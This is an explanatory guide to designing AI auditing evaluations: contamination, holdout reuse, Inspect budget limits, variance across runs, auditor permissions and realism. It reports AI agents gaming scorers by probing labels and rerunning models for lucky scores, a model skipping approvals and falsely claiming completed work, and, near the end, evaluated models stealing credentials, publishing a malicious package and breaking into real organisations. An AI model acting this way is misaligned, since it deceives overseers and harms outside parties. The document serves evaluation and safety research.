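Keeping the scorer on another machine doesn't help if the auditor already has the answer. *Contamination* is the presence of test material in a model's training data. Wang and colleagues cite studies that document it across many language-model benchmarks. Publishing research in full can easily cause it. A public code repository contains all 5,000 questions and answers for one application in NetArena, a benchmark about managing computer networks. An agent with internet access could look them up, and a model trained on that repository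 might have memorized them.

Auditing games are especially exposed to leaks because there are so few of them. An auditor trained after AuditBench's release might recognise the name of the benchmark's fictional assistant and test for each of the 14 published behaviours. It would score well, but the score would be very weak evidence of how well it would audit a coding assistant that nobody has written about.

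Evaluators can check for contamination by comparing the auditor's results on published cases with its results on new cases written after its training data was collected. A large drop on the new cases suggests contamination but doesn't prove it, because the new cases may be harder. Removing what the auditor knows about published cases is rarely practical, so the usual remedy is to write new cases and keep them private until they are no longer needed.

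### Each score gives something away

Private cases also become less reliable as a test when they are reused, even if nobody sees them. Suppose the logistics company has 50 test copies of its assistant, 25 trained to favour Halden's library and 25 not. It tries 100 versions of its auditor's instructions and keeps the one that classifies the most copies correctly. Suppose also that all 100 versions are only guessing, with a 50% chance of being right about each copy.

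A useless version gets 25 copies right on average. With 100 such versions, the chance that at least one gets 34 or more right is about 54%, even though the chance for any particular one is under 1%. A score of 34 looks convincing, so the company would quite likely adopt an auditor with a measured accuracy of 68% and a true accuracy of 50%.

The problem gets worse if the company uses the scores to decide which versions to combine. About 44 of the 100 versions will have scored above 25, and a majority vote among them on each copy will get about 40 of the 50 right, or 80%. On 50 new copies, the same vote would get about 25 right. Nobody has looked at an answer key, but the company has used the scores to select guesses that happened to fit these particular copies.

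Statisticians face the same problem with a *holdout set*, data that an analyst keeps back to test a finished model. Hardt (2015) explains in *The reusable holdout* that a holdout score is a fair estimate of a model's performance only if the model is independent of the holdout data. Changing the model because of a holdout score ends that independence. Competitors in machine learning contests can climb the public leaderboard this way without improving their models.

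*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) presents Thresholdout, an algorithm designed to slow this loss. The analyst can explore a separate training set freely, but checks results against the holdout data only through Thresholdout. If the averages on the two sets are close, the algorithm confirms that they are and reveals nothing else. If they aren't, it returns a figure with random noise added. The number of questions it can safely answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as the number of results that fail to hold up grows no faster than the square of that size. A holdout set ten times as large would therefore allow roughly 100 times as many such results.

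Counting the possible replies gives another, simpler argument for short answers. Ten pass-or-fail replies can come in only 1,024 sequences. Suppose a final check would mislead the company one time in a million if the cases were fresh. Dwork and colleagues show that after those ten replies the risk is at most 1,024 times as high, or about one in 1,000. Ten exact scores out of 50 can come in more than 100 million billion sequences, so the same calculation gives no useful limit on the risk.

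In the Halden example, the scorer could report only whether a version got at least 36 of the 50 copies right. The chance that all 100 useless versions would fail is about 88%, and if they did, the company couldn't tell which ones to combine. However, a slightly useful auditor, right 60% of the time, would pass only about 5% of the time. Coarse feedback works best as a final check on a version that has already done well on practice cases.

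These results don't apply directly to auditing. Thresholdout's guarantee assumes that the cases are independent draws from the same population. AuditBench's 56 targets share 14 behaviours and one underlying model, so they provide far less information than 56 independent cases would. A benchmark that small can't be reused much, whichever algorithm protects it.

Limiting the number of submissions may also be less effective than it seems. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had Claude agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The researchers removed all the labels from the agents' environments and had a remote service return the scores. The agents still worked out some of the labels by varying their submissions and watching the score change. They also trained models from many random starting points and kept the ones that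 happened to score best. Capping submissions stopped this only when the cap was extremely tight, at about ten submissions across hundreds of hours of work. With a looser cap, the agents did the same things but used their submissions more carefully.

### When the audit score becomes the goal

So far the score has been a way to choose an auditor. But the assistant's vendor might retrain the assistant until the audit no longer finds a preference for Halden. The retraining may have removed the preference, or only the signs of it that this audit detects.

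Research from Anthropic's fellows programme in August 2026 gives some idea of when such gains are real. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked each team of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents to reduce one of ten faults, such as deception or sycophancy, in a small open-weight model. For up to 48 hours, each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and received the model's scores on three to five benchmarks.

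The agents knew which benchmarks they were working on but never saw the test examples. For each fault, the researchers also held out another benchmark, whose data only a separate evaluator could read. They held out a Petri audit too, with a seed instruction for the auditor to invent new scenarios. They also tried the methods on larger models.

For all ten faults, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. The methods chosen for further testing also reduced the fault in Petri audits in almost every comparison, and they still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Because the researchers had chosen those methods partly by their held-out scores, for this part of the work they treat the held-out benchmark as a validation set and Petri, which they hadn't used to make any choices, as the test.

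The result depended on training against several benchmarks at once. When Chen and colleagues scored a team on a single prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score. The main experiment had used two other benchmarks for the same fault, and the method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened it by 11.9% on the other. They repeated the experiment with three jailbreak benchmarks, which test whether a disguised request can get harmful help from a model. On average, the gains on the benchmarks each team hadn't seen were close to zero.

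Even with several benchmarks, a higher leaderboard score didn't always bring a better audit score. For two of the faults, the researchers ran Petri audits on methods from different points on the leaderboard. On deception, where a lower audit score is better, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method near the middle of the leaderboard 5.4 and the winner 5.7. On prompt injection the figures were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. Nearly all of the improvement came between the untrained model and the mid-leaderboard method. With four methods tested per fault, the researchers can't say whether the gains stop there or become too small for the experiment to detect.

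Abilities that the evaluators measured only loosely also declined. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, but their check could miss drops of about 11 to 13 points. The winning methods all passed this check, even though they lowered the instruction-following score on all ten faults, and by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them.

Some agents also tried to cheat. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, and in 26 of those cases the agent had rerun the same model in the hope of a higher score by luck, which is also how the best of the 100 useless auditors looked good. No flagged method became a reported result. The monitor could read the agents' written reasoning, where Anthropic says this model's attempts to misbehave still tend to appear. Future models' attempts may not appear there.

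In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours writing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, with the goal of improving its Petri scores on all ten faults. The best data closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the released model. Like the 70.9% that failed to carry over, the 65% was measured with the same scores the agent was trying to improve. The agent had to improve on ten faults at once without making any of them significantly worse, which makes a narrow trick less likely. Still, a different audit, with unfamiliar seeds and preferably another judge, would be needed to show how much of the gain is real.

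Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated alignment research could produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments even when the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone. If the vendor trains its assistant to pass the logistics company's audit, the company should test the assistant with seeds the vendor has never seen.

### Keeping the duties apart

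Most of these leaks become harder if no single person or process controls the cases, the audit and the score. The logistics company could have one engineer prepare the test copies, write the answer keys, and store the keys under an account that neither the auditor nor its developers can use. The auditor would get access to one test copy and nothing else from the game. When the auditor finished, the harness would copy the report out of the environment and lock it. A scorer running in a separate process with its own credentials would open the answer key only after the report was locked.

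Chen and colleagues used much of this arrangement. They kept the held-out data under a separate user account, and the operating system prevented the agents' account from reading it. The agents submitted a trained model rather than a list of predictions, and the evaluator returned only overall figures. This setup also made it harder for agents to recover labels by changing one answer at a time, as those in the earlier study had done.

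The answers must stay hidden from both people and agents until the report is final. A developer who already knows that the planted fault is a preference for Halden may read "the assistant sometimes makes unusual choices of library" as a success. Locking the report before revealing the answers also prevents anyone from making that sentence more specific afterwards. Chen and colleagues had their agents describe each method before training and froze the descriptions before any results came in, so that an agent couldn't invent a reason for its success later.

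The company also needs two sets of cases. Developers can use the practice cases as often as they like and see the full results. The reserve cases are for deciding whether a finished auditor is good enough, and developers should learn only whether it passed. Once the company changes its auditor because of a reserve result, those cases belong in the practice set. After their agents kept finding new shortcuts around every repair, Wen and colleagues similarly recommended testing the agents' ideas on entirely new datasets.

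Retiring cases is expensive because every new test copy needs its own training run, so a company with a small budget will be tempted to reuse its reserve cases. If it does, it should at least report how many times it has used them and how many versions of the auditor it compared. A score of 34 out of 50 is weaker evidence of an auditor's skill if that auditor was the best of 100 than if it was the only one tried, because the top score among many may owe more to chance.

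### Secret cases and outside checks

When the cases are private, outsiders such as customers and regulators can't tell whether the cases were difficult, whether the answer keys were right, or whether the company dropped the ones its auditor failed. Publishing the cases lets outsiders check all of that, but the next auditor may have trained on them.

A partial solution is to publish a *hash* of the cases and answer keys before the audit, then release both afterwards. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different hash. Outsiders can recalculate it from the released files and confirm that nobody changed a case or an answer after seeing the auditor's report.

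If the file contains only a short answer such as "favours Halden's library", someone could hash a list of likely answers and find the match, so the company should add a long random string to the file before hashing it. A single hash should also cover the whole set of cases. If the company publishes 20 separate hashes and later releases the files for only 12, nobody will know what happened in the other eight.

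A matching hash shows that the cases stayed the same, but not that they were any good or that the auditor's developers hadn't seen them beforehand. Once the company releases the cases, it can't reuse them as secret cases. It could release only some and keep the rest for another round, provided that a public random draw decides which, since a company free to choose would be tempted to release the cases on which its auditor did well.

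## How is an audit held to a budget, and what does a result at that budget show?

An auditor's score applies only to the budget at which it was measured. The plain-chat auditor in AuditBench succeeded in 35.5% of runs when the harness limited it to 25,000 tokens, but that result doesn't show how often it would succeed with 5,000 or 100,000. The budget also affects how strong a null result is as evidence.

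### What each limit counts

Petri runs on Inspect, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) that can limit a run in seven ways. UK AISI's *Setting Limits* describes what each limit counts and when Inspect checks it, which determines how far a run can exceed the limit.

| Limit | What it counts | When Inspect checks it | Likely overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens | Everything that any model in the run reads or writes | At each model call | The whole of the last call |
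| Output tokens only | What the models write, including their reasoning | At each model call | The last answer |
| Turns | Model calls that produce a message | After each such call | About one call |
| Messages | All messages in one conversation, including tool results | Before each model call and when the conversation changes | The messages added in one step |
| Clock time | Time since the run began | Continuously | Until the program next reaches a point where it can stop |
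| Working time | Clock time minus most waiting | Periodically, for instance at model calls | The step in progress |
| Money | Tokens multiplied by prices the user has entered | At each model call | The cost of the last call |

By default, Inspect's limit on all tokens counts repeated text. A model retains nothing from its earlier calls, so the harness resends the conversation with each call, and those tokens are counted again each time. A run can also exceed the limit. For example, a run that has used 499,000 of its 500,000 tokens can still make another call, and if that call reads 60,000 tokens and writes 4,000, the run ends at 563,000. If several calls are in progress at once, each can add to the overshoot.

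These rules also depend on the software version. According to UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026), version 0.3.277 of Inspect, released on 6 October, was the first to block calls once the token or cost limit is reached. Later that month, the developers fixed an error that undercounted usage when one call led to several billed requests, and two errors in the measurement of working time. Two audits set to the same limit may therefore have had different budgets, so a report should give the version along with the limit.

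A dollar limit is only as accurate as the prices used to calculate spending. Users enter separate prices for input, output, cache writes and cache reads. The provider's cache stores text so that a model can read it again at a lower price. In UK AISI's sample price list, one model's cached input costs a twentieth as much as its ordinary input. An audit that uses the cache well can therefore get many more turns for the same money.

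Clock time includes time spent waiting for a provider, so the same audit may get fewer turns when the provider is busy. Working time excludes most of that waiting, but it can also miss real work, such as programs running in the background. UK AISI therefore recommends always setting a clock limit as well. In its example, a run gets 10 minutes of working time and no more than 30 minutes of clock time.

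Turns are easier to understand, but Petri and Inspect count them differently. Petri's default limit of 30 counts the auditor's turns. Inspect's limit counts calls to any model, so a limit of 30 there would allow at most 15 exchanges between auditor and target. Petri can also show the auditor a running count, such as "turn 5 of 30", but Meridian Labs leaves this off by default. An auditor that can't see how many turns remain is more likely to use them on preparations.

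When a run reaches a limit, Inspect ends it and passes whatever exists so far to the scorer, without reporting an error. UK AISI notes that the scorer will nearly always mark such a run as incorrect, which is a cautious result in a test of ability. In an audit, the same procedure can produce a falsely reassuring result, because a run that ends during the preparations contains no bad behaviour for the judge to score. Inspect records each run's turn count and its use of any token limit. The company should use these records to report runs that ended at a limit separately from runs in which the auditor finished its search and found nothing.

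### Limits inside limits

An auditor may hand part of its work to another agent, which needs its own budget. Suppose the company allows 500,000 tokens for the whole audit and 100,000 for an agent that reads the repository. Every token the reading agent uses counts against both limits. Turn and cost limits work the same way, but for messages Inspect checks only the innermost limit. If a developer sets a limit of 50 messages for the audit and 200 for one part of it, that part can use 200.

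The way the harness started the reading agent determines what happens when the agent reaches its limit. If the auditor called it as a tool, the auditor receives a message about the limit and continues. If it was running as the main agent, the whole run ends. If a developer ran it directly from a program, the program receives the error, and its code determines what happens next.

Inspect lets developers exempt a block of code from the token, turn, cost and working-time limits. It also suspends those limits itself while a monitor watches the run, and while an approver or reviewer checks a tool call or its result. This keeps the safety checks from using up the auditor's allowance, but a run with a $2 limit can cost more than $2. The log includes the extra usage. The clock-time limit still applies, so a slow approver can use up an audit's time without using any of its token allowance.

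### What the headline budget leaves out

The judge's work can also fall outside the budget, because Inspect scores a run even after it has reached its limit. Meridian Labs warns that a transcript that includes abandoned branches can be longer than the turn limit multiplied by the size of a turn. The judge reads the transcript only once per audit, and the auditor usually uses the most tokens. But judging every transcript three times to reduce noise triples what the company pays for that reading.

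Helper models can use many more tokens than the auditor's budget counts. In AuditBench, the auditor's allowance excluded tool output, and a scaffolded tool could collect answers of up to 128 tokens each from the target. One request for 100 answers could therefore return 12,800 tokens, more than half the allowance, while only the request itself counted against it.

The Petri summaries in AuditBench required even more hidden compute. Before the auditor started, Sheshadri and colleagues had run about 318 Petri conversations of up to 15 turns with each target, and a judge had scored all of them.

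AuditBench therefore compares tools when the auditor writes the same amount, not when the total cost is the same. The scaffolded tools may still be better value, but testing that would require giving the plain-chat auditor extra runs until both cost the same. When the logistics company compares two auditors, it should include the cost of the target, judge and helpers in each total.

### When the target uses up the budget

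The auditor has to read the target's answers, so long answers can use up its token budget. Suppose the auditor writes 300 tokens per turn, the coding assistant answers in 500, and both reread the whole conversation before writing. If the company limits the two models to a combined 500,000 tokens, read and written, the audit ends after 25 exchanges. With answers of 5,000 tokens, it ends after ten, even though the auditor has worked in exactly the same way.

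The company could count only the tokens the auditor writes. An allowance of 9,000 tokens would then give the auditor 30 turns, however long the assistant's answers were, but it wouldn't limit the cost of reading them. Over 30 turns, the auditor would read about 350,000 tokens with the brief assistant and 2.3 million with the long-winded one. At $2 per million tokens, without a cache discount, that reading would cost $0.70 with the brief assistant and $4.61 with the long-winded one.

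In Petri, the target can also use up the auditor's token allowance, even though it counts only what the auditor writes, because the auditor must write every file the target opens. If the target opens ten files and the auditor invents 400 tokens for each, that uses 4,000 of the 9,000 tokens allowed before the auditor has asked anything about Halden.

Capping the length of each answer helps, but a low cap can cut off the evidence. AuditBench's 128-token cap might leave enough room to show that a coding assistant imports Halden's library, but not enough to include its reason for doing so. It is better to give the target a separate allowance, with a generous cap on each answer and a limit on the total cost. If the target uses up its allowance before the auditor has finished, the company should call the audit inconclusive, because otherwise an assistant could pass just by writing a lot.

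### How much identical runs differ

Results vary between runs even when every run gets the same budget. The best measurements of this variation come from coding agents. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested agents on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with automated tests. They combined three models with two scaffolds and two randomness settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on every problem, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

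For each combination, the gap between the lowest and highest of its ten success rates was between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points. For example, one model solved 21.4% of the problems in its worst run and 26.4% in its best. The variation remained when the researchers turned off deliberate randomness. Two runs usually diverged within the first 1% of the text, and a small difference in wording could lead to a different search command and eventually to success instead of failure.

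Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many runs a comparison needs to have an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement at the usual 5% significance threshold. With the median variation they observed, detecting a five-point improvement takes 2 runs of each agent, a two-point improvement about 9, and a one-point improvement 36. Halving the improvement roughly quadruples the number of runs needed.

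The logistics company can't copy the figure of 9, because each of those runs averaged over 500 problems, which kept the differences between runs small. An audit with 20 independent choices of library is much noisier. If the assistant picks Halden 60% of the time, the standard deviation of the observed share is about 11 percentage points, compared with a median of 1.5 points in the study. To distinguish a rate of 60% from an impartial assistant's rate of one third with the same reliability, the company would need roughly 50 independent choices from each assistant.

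### What repeated runs can find

Repeating an audit also gives the auditor more chances to find a fault. If each run finds it with probability p and the runs are independent, all n runs miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so at least one finds it with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At AuditBench's average rate of 35.5%, five independent runs would find the fault about 89% of the time.

That figure assumes that all the targets are equally difficult. Suppose the auditor succeeds in 70% of runs on half the models and in 1% of runs on the other half. The average success rate per run is still 35.5%, but five runs find the fault in nearly all of the easy models and only about 5% of the hard ones, or 52% overall. Repetition adds little on the easy models because the auditor would probably have found the fault in the first or second run anyway.

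In the coding study, for example, one agent solved 34.4% of the problems on an average attempt. If every problem had been equally difficult, the agent would have solved about 88% of them at least once in five attempts, but it solved 52.9%. It also solved 15.5% of the problems on all five attempts, whereas equal difficulty would predict about 0.5%. The agent was nearly certain to solve some problems and nearly certain to fail others.

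AuditBench's targets are just as uneven. If the plain-chat success rates were exact and applied equally to every target with the behaviour, an auditor would need two runs to have a 95% chance of at least one success on the animal-welfare behaviour, ten on deference to users and 47 on scepticism about AI regulation. An audit planned around the average success rate would use more runs than it needed on animal welfare and probably miss the scepticism about AI regulation.

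Slocum, Palan and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI-HuggingFace*, tried to reproduce the behaviour behind the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. They built an automated auditor on top of Petri and gave it only general descriptions of four behaviours, such as misusing shared storage or passing exploits to other agents. In repeated independent audits, the auditor produced all four in its target, an open-weight model. But the number of attempts varied greatly, and the rarest behaviour, asking other agents for help, accounted for most of the total cost.

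Repeating an audit also raises the chance of a false alarm, by the same formula. An auditing model mentioned earlier flagged 36% of benign runs. If it had that false-alarm rate on every benign model, and one alarm were enough to judge a model faulty, five runs would wrongly judge 89% of benign models faulty. Five runs at AuditBench's average rate would find a real fault equally often.

The company can require several hits, or have a person check each one. Suppose the auditor raises a false alarm in 5% of runs. A rule that accepts any hit in 16 runs would wrongly flag 56% of impartial assistants, while a rule that requires three hits would wrongly flag about 4%. The stricter rule would still catch 96% of assistants with a fault that the auditor detects in 35.5% of runs. But it would miss most rare faults, so a company worried about those has to read the transcripts behind single hits.

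Petri's summary scores involve a similar choice. By default, Inspect averages a scenario's scores over repeated runs. If one run in 20 gets an 8 and the others get a 1, the average is 1.35, which barely reflects the bad run. Users can ask for the maximum instead, which would be 8. But the maximum tends to rise with the number of runs, so the highest score from five runs isn't comparable with the highest from 20.

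### What silence shows

Suppose the company makes 16 independent runs and none finds a preference for Halden. The true hit rate per run could still be above zero. If it were 17%, all 16 runs would miss about 5% of the time, and at higher rates this would happen less often, so 17% is the 95% upper bound on the hit rate. The bound is roughly three divided by the number of runs, so lowering it to 1% takes about 300 runs with no hits.

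The bound applies to this auditor's hit rate with this scenario and budget, not to how often the assistant favours Halden. An auditor that always ran out of turns before asking about libraries would produce 16 runs without a hit, however biased the assistant was.

To learn more from the 16 misses, the company needs to know how often the auditor gets a hit on test copies that are known to favour Halden. If it gets a hit in 60% of runs on those copies, the chance of 16 misses in a row is less than one in a million, and the company can be confident that its assistant has no preference as easy to detect as the planted one. If it gets a hit in 5% of runs, the chance is 44%, so the misses show very little. The auditor needs the same budget on the test copies as in the real audit. If it had 100 turns for each test copy and 30 for the real assistant, its hit rate on the copies would not show how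 likely it was to detect a similar preference in the assistant.

Runs that find nothing give no evidence about scenarios the auditor never tried, however many runs there are. For example, the assistant might recommend Halden's queue library only in projects that already use another Halden product. If the auditor's web shop never includes one, the auditor won't find the fault in 16 runs or in 16,000. Repeating one scenario measures its hit rate more precisely, while varying the scenarios covers more of the situations in which a fault might appear. The company needs some of both, and it should report how many scenarios it tried and how many runs it made.

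### When to stop

Stopping at the first hit saves money, and it does no harm if the company only wants to know whether the assistant ever shows a preference and has a person check the hit. But it inflates the estimated hit rate. If the true rate is 10% and the company divides one by the number of runs, it will report 26% on average, because an early hit raises the estimate far more than a late hit can lower it. To stop early and still get a fair estimate, the company can decide in advance to stop at the third hit, then divide two by one less than the number of runs.

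Extending an audit after a null result raises the chance of a false alarm. If 5% of runs on an impartial assistant produce a false alarm, the chance of at least one in 16 runs is 56%. If the company orders 16 more runs whenever the first 16 raise no alarm, the chance rises to 81%, and if it continues until a run raises an alarm, it will eventually get one. A report that mentions only the last batch would make the false alarm look like the result of a small search.

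If the behavior doesn't appear in the extra runs either, the company can safely count them all. Its absence from 32 runs lowers the upper bound on its rate to about 9%, even if the last 16 runs were unplanned. The problem is extending an audit only when the result is unwelcome. A vendor could bias a result in the opposite direction by comparing its assistant with an impartial one after every batch and stopping as soon as the difference looked small.

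If two assistants are equally impartial, a company that runs the standard 5% test for a difference in impartiality after each of five equal batches will wrongly find one about 14% of the time. Stricter thresholds for repeated testing keep the overall rate at 5%, but only if the analyst chooses the testing schedule beforehand.

Before the first run, the company should therefore write down the scenarios, the budget for each run, the number of runs, what counts as a hit, and when it will stop. The plan also needs a rule for replacing broken runs, based on the audit's quality scores and not on the assistant's behaviour. Without this rule, somebody could declare an inconvenient run broken and repeat it. The company can still investigate further if the results raise new questions, provided it reports planned and unplanned runs separately.

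### Many short audits or a few long ones

A company with a fixed budget can make many short runs or a few long ones. The cost of a run rises faster than its number of turns, because the models have more to reread at each turn. With the brief assistant from the earlier example, an audit of 120 turns uses nearly 16 times as many tokens as one of 30 turns. Caching and *compaction*, which condenses older parts of the conversation, both make rereading cheaper, although Meridian Labs warns that compaction loses some detail.

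But a short run may end before the fault can appear. *Gym-Anything* (2026), which presents a framework for turning ordinary software into test environments for agents, reports one model's success rate on long computer tasks. The rate was 2.0% when the model took about 50 steps on average, 2.5% at 100, 6.5% at about 200 and 11.5% at about 1,300. Most of the tasks probably can't be done in under 100 steps. Similarly, if a coding assistant begins to favour Halden only after 40 exchanges, an audit of 30 exchanges can't find the preference, however many times it is repeated.

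The most relevant experiment with auditors, in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026), compared three ways of running Petri on 50 seeds. The first was a single conversation of up to 30 auditor turns. The second gave the auditor 235 turns, which it could spread over many branches, and did not let it stop early. The third also used 30 turns but cost about as much as the 235-turn audits, because the extra money went to making each auditor action more realistic. The auditor drafted four versions of each action, revised them using feedback from a copy of the target, and continued with the one that looked most like real use.

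On all three targets, the worst branch of the 235-turn audits showed more concerning behaviour than either alternative. The long audits were also easier to recognise as tests. The researchers showed a copy of the target an audit transcript and a transcript of real use and asked which was more realistic. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the audit in 28% of comparisons for the resource-intensive 30-turn method and 18% for the 235-turn audits, even when the researchers used the most realistic branch of the latter.

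This is good evidence that a larger audit budget can bring out more bad behaviour, but it doesn't show that long audits are better than many short ones. Ahlqvist and colleagues took the worst result from many branches, and the worst of many attempts will usually look worse than a single attempt. A fairer test, which they didn't run, would compare one audit of 235 turns with the worst of about eight separate audits of 30 turns.

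Some faults seem to need longer conversations to appear. Claude Opus 4.8 more often skipped required approvals or claimed to have done things it hadn't done in the more realistic audits, which were also longer and developed more gradually. It had fewer opportunities to do either in the shorter, ordinary audits.

Slocum and colleagues also tried running audits in waves, with a reviewing agent that read each wave's results and suggested ideas for the next. For the behaviour that was hardest to produce, this cut the computation needed for an 80% chance of success by a factor of 2.2. They tested waves only on that behaviour, and the auditor already knew what it was looking for. The formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ doesn't apply to waves, because it assumes independent runs and each wave depends on the results of the last. A company that uses waves to search for a fault would need a fresh set of independent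 runs to measure how often the fault occurs.

Research on other agents also suggests that a mixture may work best. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 100 agents the same task in different arrangements. Ten teams of ten did better than 100 independent agents on 10 of 12 tasks, and better than one team of 100 on all four tasks where the researchers tried it. But the researchers could check every attempt automatically and keep the best. An audit of a real assistant has no such automatic check, and selecting the most alarming of 100 reports would also select false alarms.

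A company can choose how long its audit runs should be by measuring how much the extra turns add. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) estimates how much an agent still gains as a session continues and uses this to divide a fixed budget between longer sessions and more sessions. The logistics company could do something similar with its test copies by recording the turn at which each successful run first found the preference for Halden. If nearly all the hits come before turn 20, it should make more runs of 20 turns. If hits still come at turn 30, the limit is probably too low. The company can use these trials to set the length for the real audit, as long as it does so before the audit begins.

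## Which tools and permissions should the auditor have?

A larger budget helps only if the auditor can reach the evidence. The logistics company could limit its auditor to chatting with the coding assistant, or could also let it read the company's repository, run the code that the assistant writes and install packages from the internet. Each added permission lets the auditor learn more, but also do more damage if it makes a mistake or follows an instruction hidden in something it reads.

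### What each level of access reveals

An auditor with chat access sees only what the target writes. Customers can usually get this access without the vendor's help, and it carries little risk. But the auditor can easily miss a fault that appears only in unusual situations.

An auditor that controls the system prompt can create those situations, and prefilling the target's answers can also bring out rare behaviour. But the more of the conversation the auditor writes, the harder it is to apply the result to normal use. If the system prompt praises Halden, or the prefilled answer already imports Halden's library, the target's choice is very weak evidence of a preference. Meridian Labs leaves prefilling off by default in Petri because many of the newest models no longer allow it.

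To read or alter the target's activations, the auditor needs a copy of the model running on a machine it controls. *Petri-Style Harness*, an adaptation of Petri, lets the auditor either query the target through the vendor's interface and see only its output, or steer the activations of a target running on a graphics processor inside a sandbox. Few vendors would hand over a commercial model for this, because the recipient could leak or copy it. Evidence from activations can also be ambiguous. When Anthropic studied the activations of its own Claude Mythos 5 after a security incident, the results only weakly suggested that the model's statements differed from its internal state.

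An auditor that can fine-tune the target, or train it further on new examples, can test for a behaviour that it has never managed to bring out. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* presents a method based on how easily a model learns the behaviour. The researchers train the model on a few hundred blatant examples but update only a random fraction of the trainable weights, with the best results between 3% and 25%. A model that already has the tendency should need only a small change to show it openly. They measure this with the ratio

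R = e(p) / e(1)

where e(p) is how strongly the model shows the behaviour after training with a fraction p of the weights, and e(1) is how strongly it does so after training with all of them. They then compare R with the result for a model that doesn't seem to have the behaviour, or with the results for other behaviours in the same model.

One test used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model that sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. With 5% of the weights trained, R was 0.64 for this behaviour. It was 0.00 for both lashing out at users and recommending hard drugs, neither of which an earlier large search had found in the model. The method also distinguished five small models with planted behaviours from their controls, which ten prompting attacks had failed to do.

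Nobody knows yet how often this method misses a real fault or raises a false alarm, and the researchers haven't compared it with other methods in a realistic audit. It needs examples of the suspected behaviour, so it can't find behaviour that nobody has thought of. It doesn't reveal the trigger, so if the coding assistant learned to favour Halden unusually quickly, the company still wouldn't know which projects were affected. A model that knew Halden's library well might also learn quickly. The training produces a copy of the assistant that openly favours Halden, which the company would have to keep out of use.

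Training data can show where a behaviour may have come from, but it doesn't always. Anthropic searched training data going back to its Claude 4 models for the source of a reasoning fault in Mythos 5 and found no single root cause. Training data may also contain private material, and in an auditing game it can reveal the answer.

### Simulated and real tools

The target also needs tools, which can be real or, as in a standard Petri audit, invented. According to Meridian Labs' *Auditor Tools*, an invented tool is a name, a description and a list of parameters, with no program behind it. If the target tries to delete the web shop's database, no data is lost because the database doesn't exist. But the auditor has to keep track of every file it has invented, and a contradiction can reveal the test.

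Users can add tools that run real code, such as database queries, web requests or other programs. These tools give more consistent results, but they also have real effects. Meridian Labs' example database tool runs any query it receives, including one that deletes a table, so users should connect it only to a copy of their data.

The Dish add-on puts the target in a real coding scaffold. The auditor still invents most of the tool results, but tools for planning and bookkeeping actually run, according to Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish*.

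Invented tools are enough for most of the Halden audit, because the company wants to know which library the assistant chooses and can see that in the code without running it.

### Why realism calls for wider access

Giving the auditor real tools and files is meant to make a test harder to recognise. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave a Petri auditor a folder of real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. The folder had an index, and the auditor had tools to list the files, read them and use them in the audit. The researchers ran 50 audits, ten for each of five scenarios. In every scenario, the target had to fix a bug without changing the tests, but one test was impossible to pass.

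A judge model compared audits with real use, following a method similar to Ahlqvist and colleagues'. The *realism win rate* is the share of comparisons in which the judge found the audit more realistic. If the judge couldn't tell the two apart, the rate would be about 50%. It was 4.6% for ordinary Petri and 32.8% for Petri with the real material. In one scenario examined more closely, the real material made the judge much less likely to say that an audit looked like a test because it was too clean. The judge mentioned inconsistent tool results slightly more often, probably because the auditor had more complicated projects to keep track of.

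The exact figures depend on the real transcripts used for comparison, and there were only 25, all from the first author's own coding sessions. The added realism didn't significantly change how often the target, Claude Sonnet 4.5, cheated on the tests. Real files also did little for a scenario that was itself implausible. In one scenario, the target learned that it would soon be shut down, and the win rate was near 0% even with the real material. Rewriting the seed raised it to 15.0%, and adding the real material to the rewritten version raised it only to 19.3%.

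Evaluators who want realism therefore have a reason to grant wider permissions. The most convincing web shop is the company's own, and the most consistent results come from tools that actually run, some of which need the internet. But the auditor in this study only had to read files the researchers had chosen, and real system prompts and tool definitions made the audits substantially more realistic even without any codebases. The logistics company can probably get much of the benefit from a small folder of copied files, without opening its whole repository to the auditor.

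### When evaluated models reached real systems

Two disclosures from summer 2026 show what can happen when a capable model has an open internet connection. The models were agents being tested on their hacking ability, without the usual filters against misuse. But an auditor with the same access could reach the same systems, and so could a target with real tools.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports on a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models gained access to the systems of three real organisations. According to the prompt, the models were in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which provided the test environment.

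In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from a company and reached a database containing several hundred rows of production data. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software registry, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's infrastructure. In the sixth run, an internal research model broke into a third organisation's application, then stopped when it concluded that the system was real. Two of the three organisations hadn't noticed anything before Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

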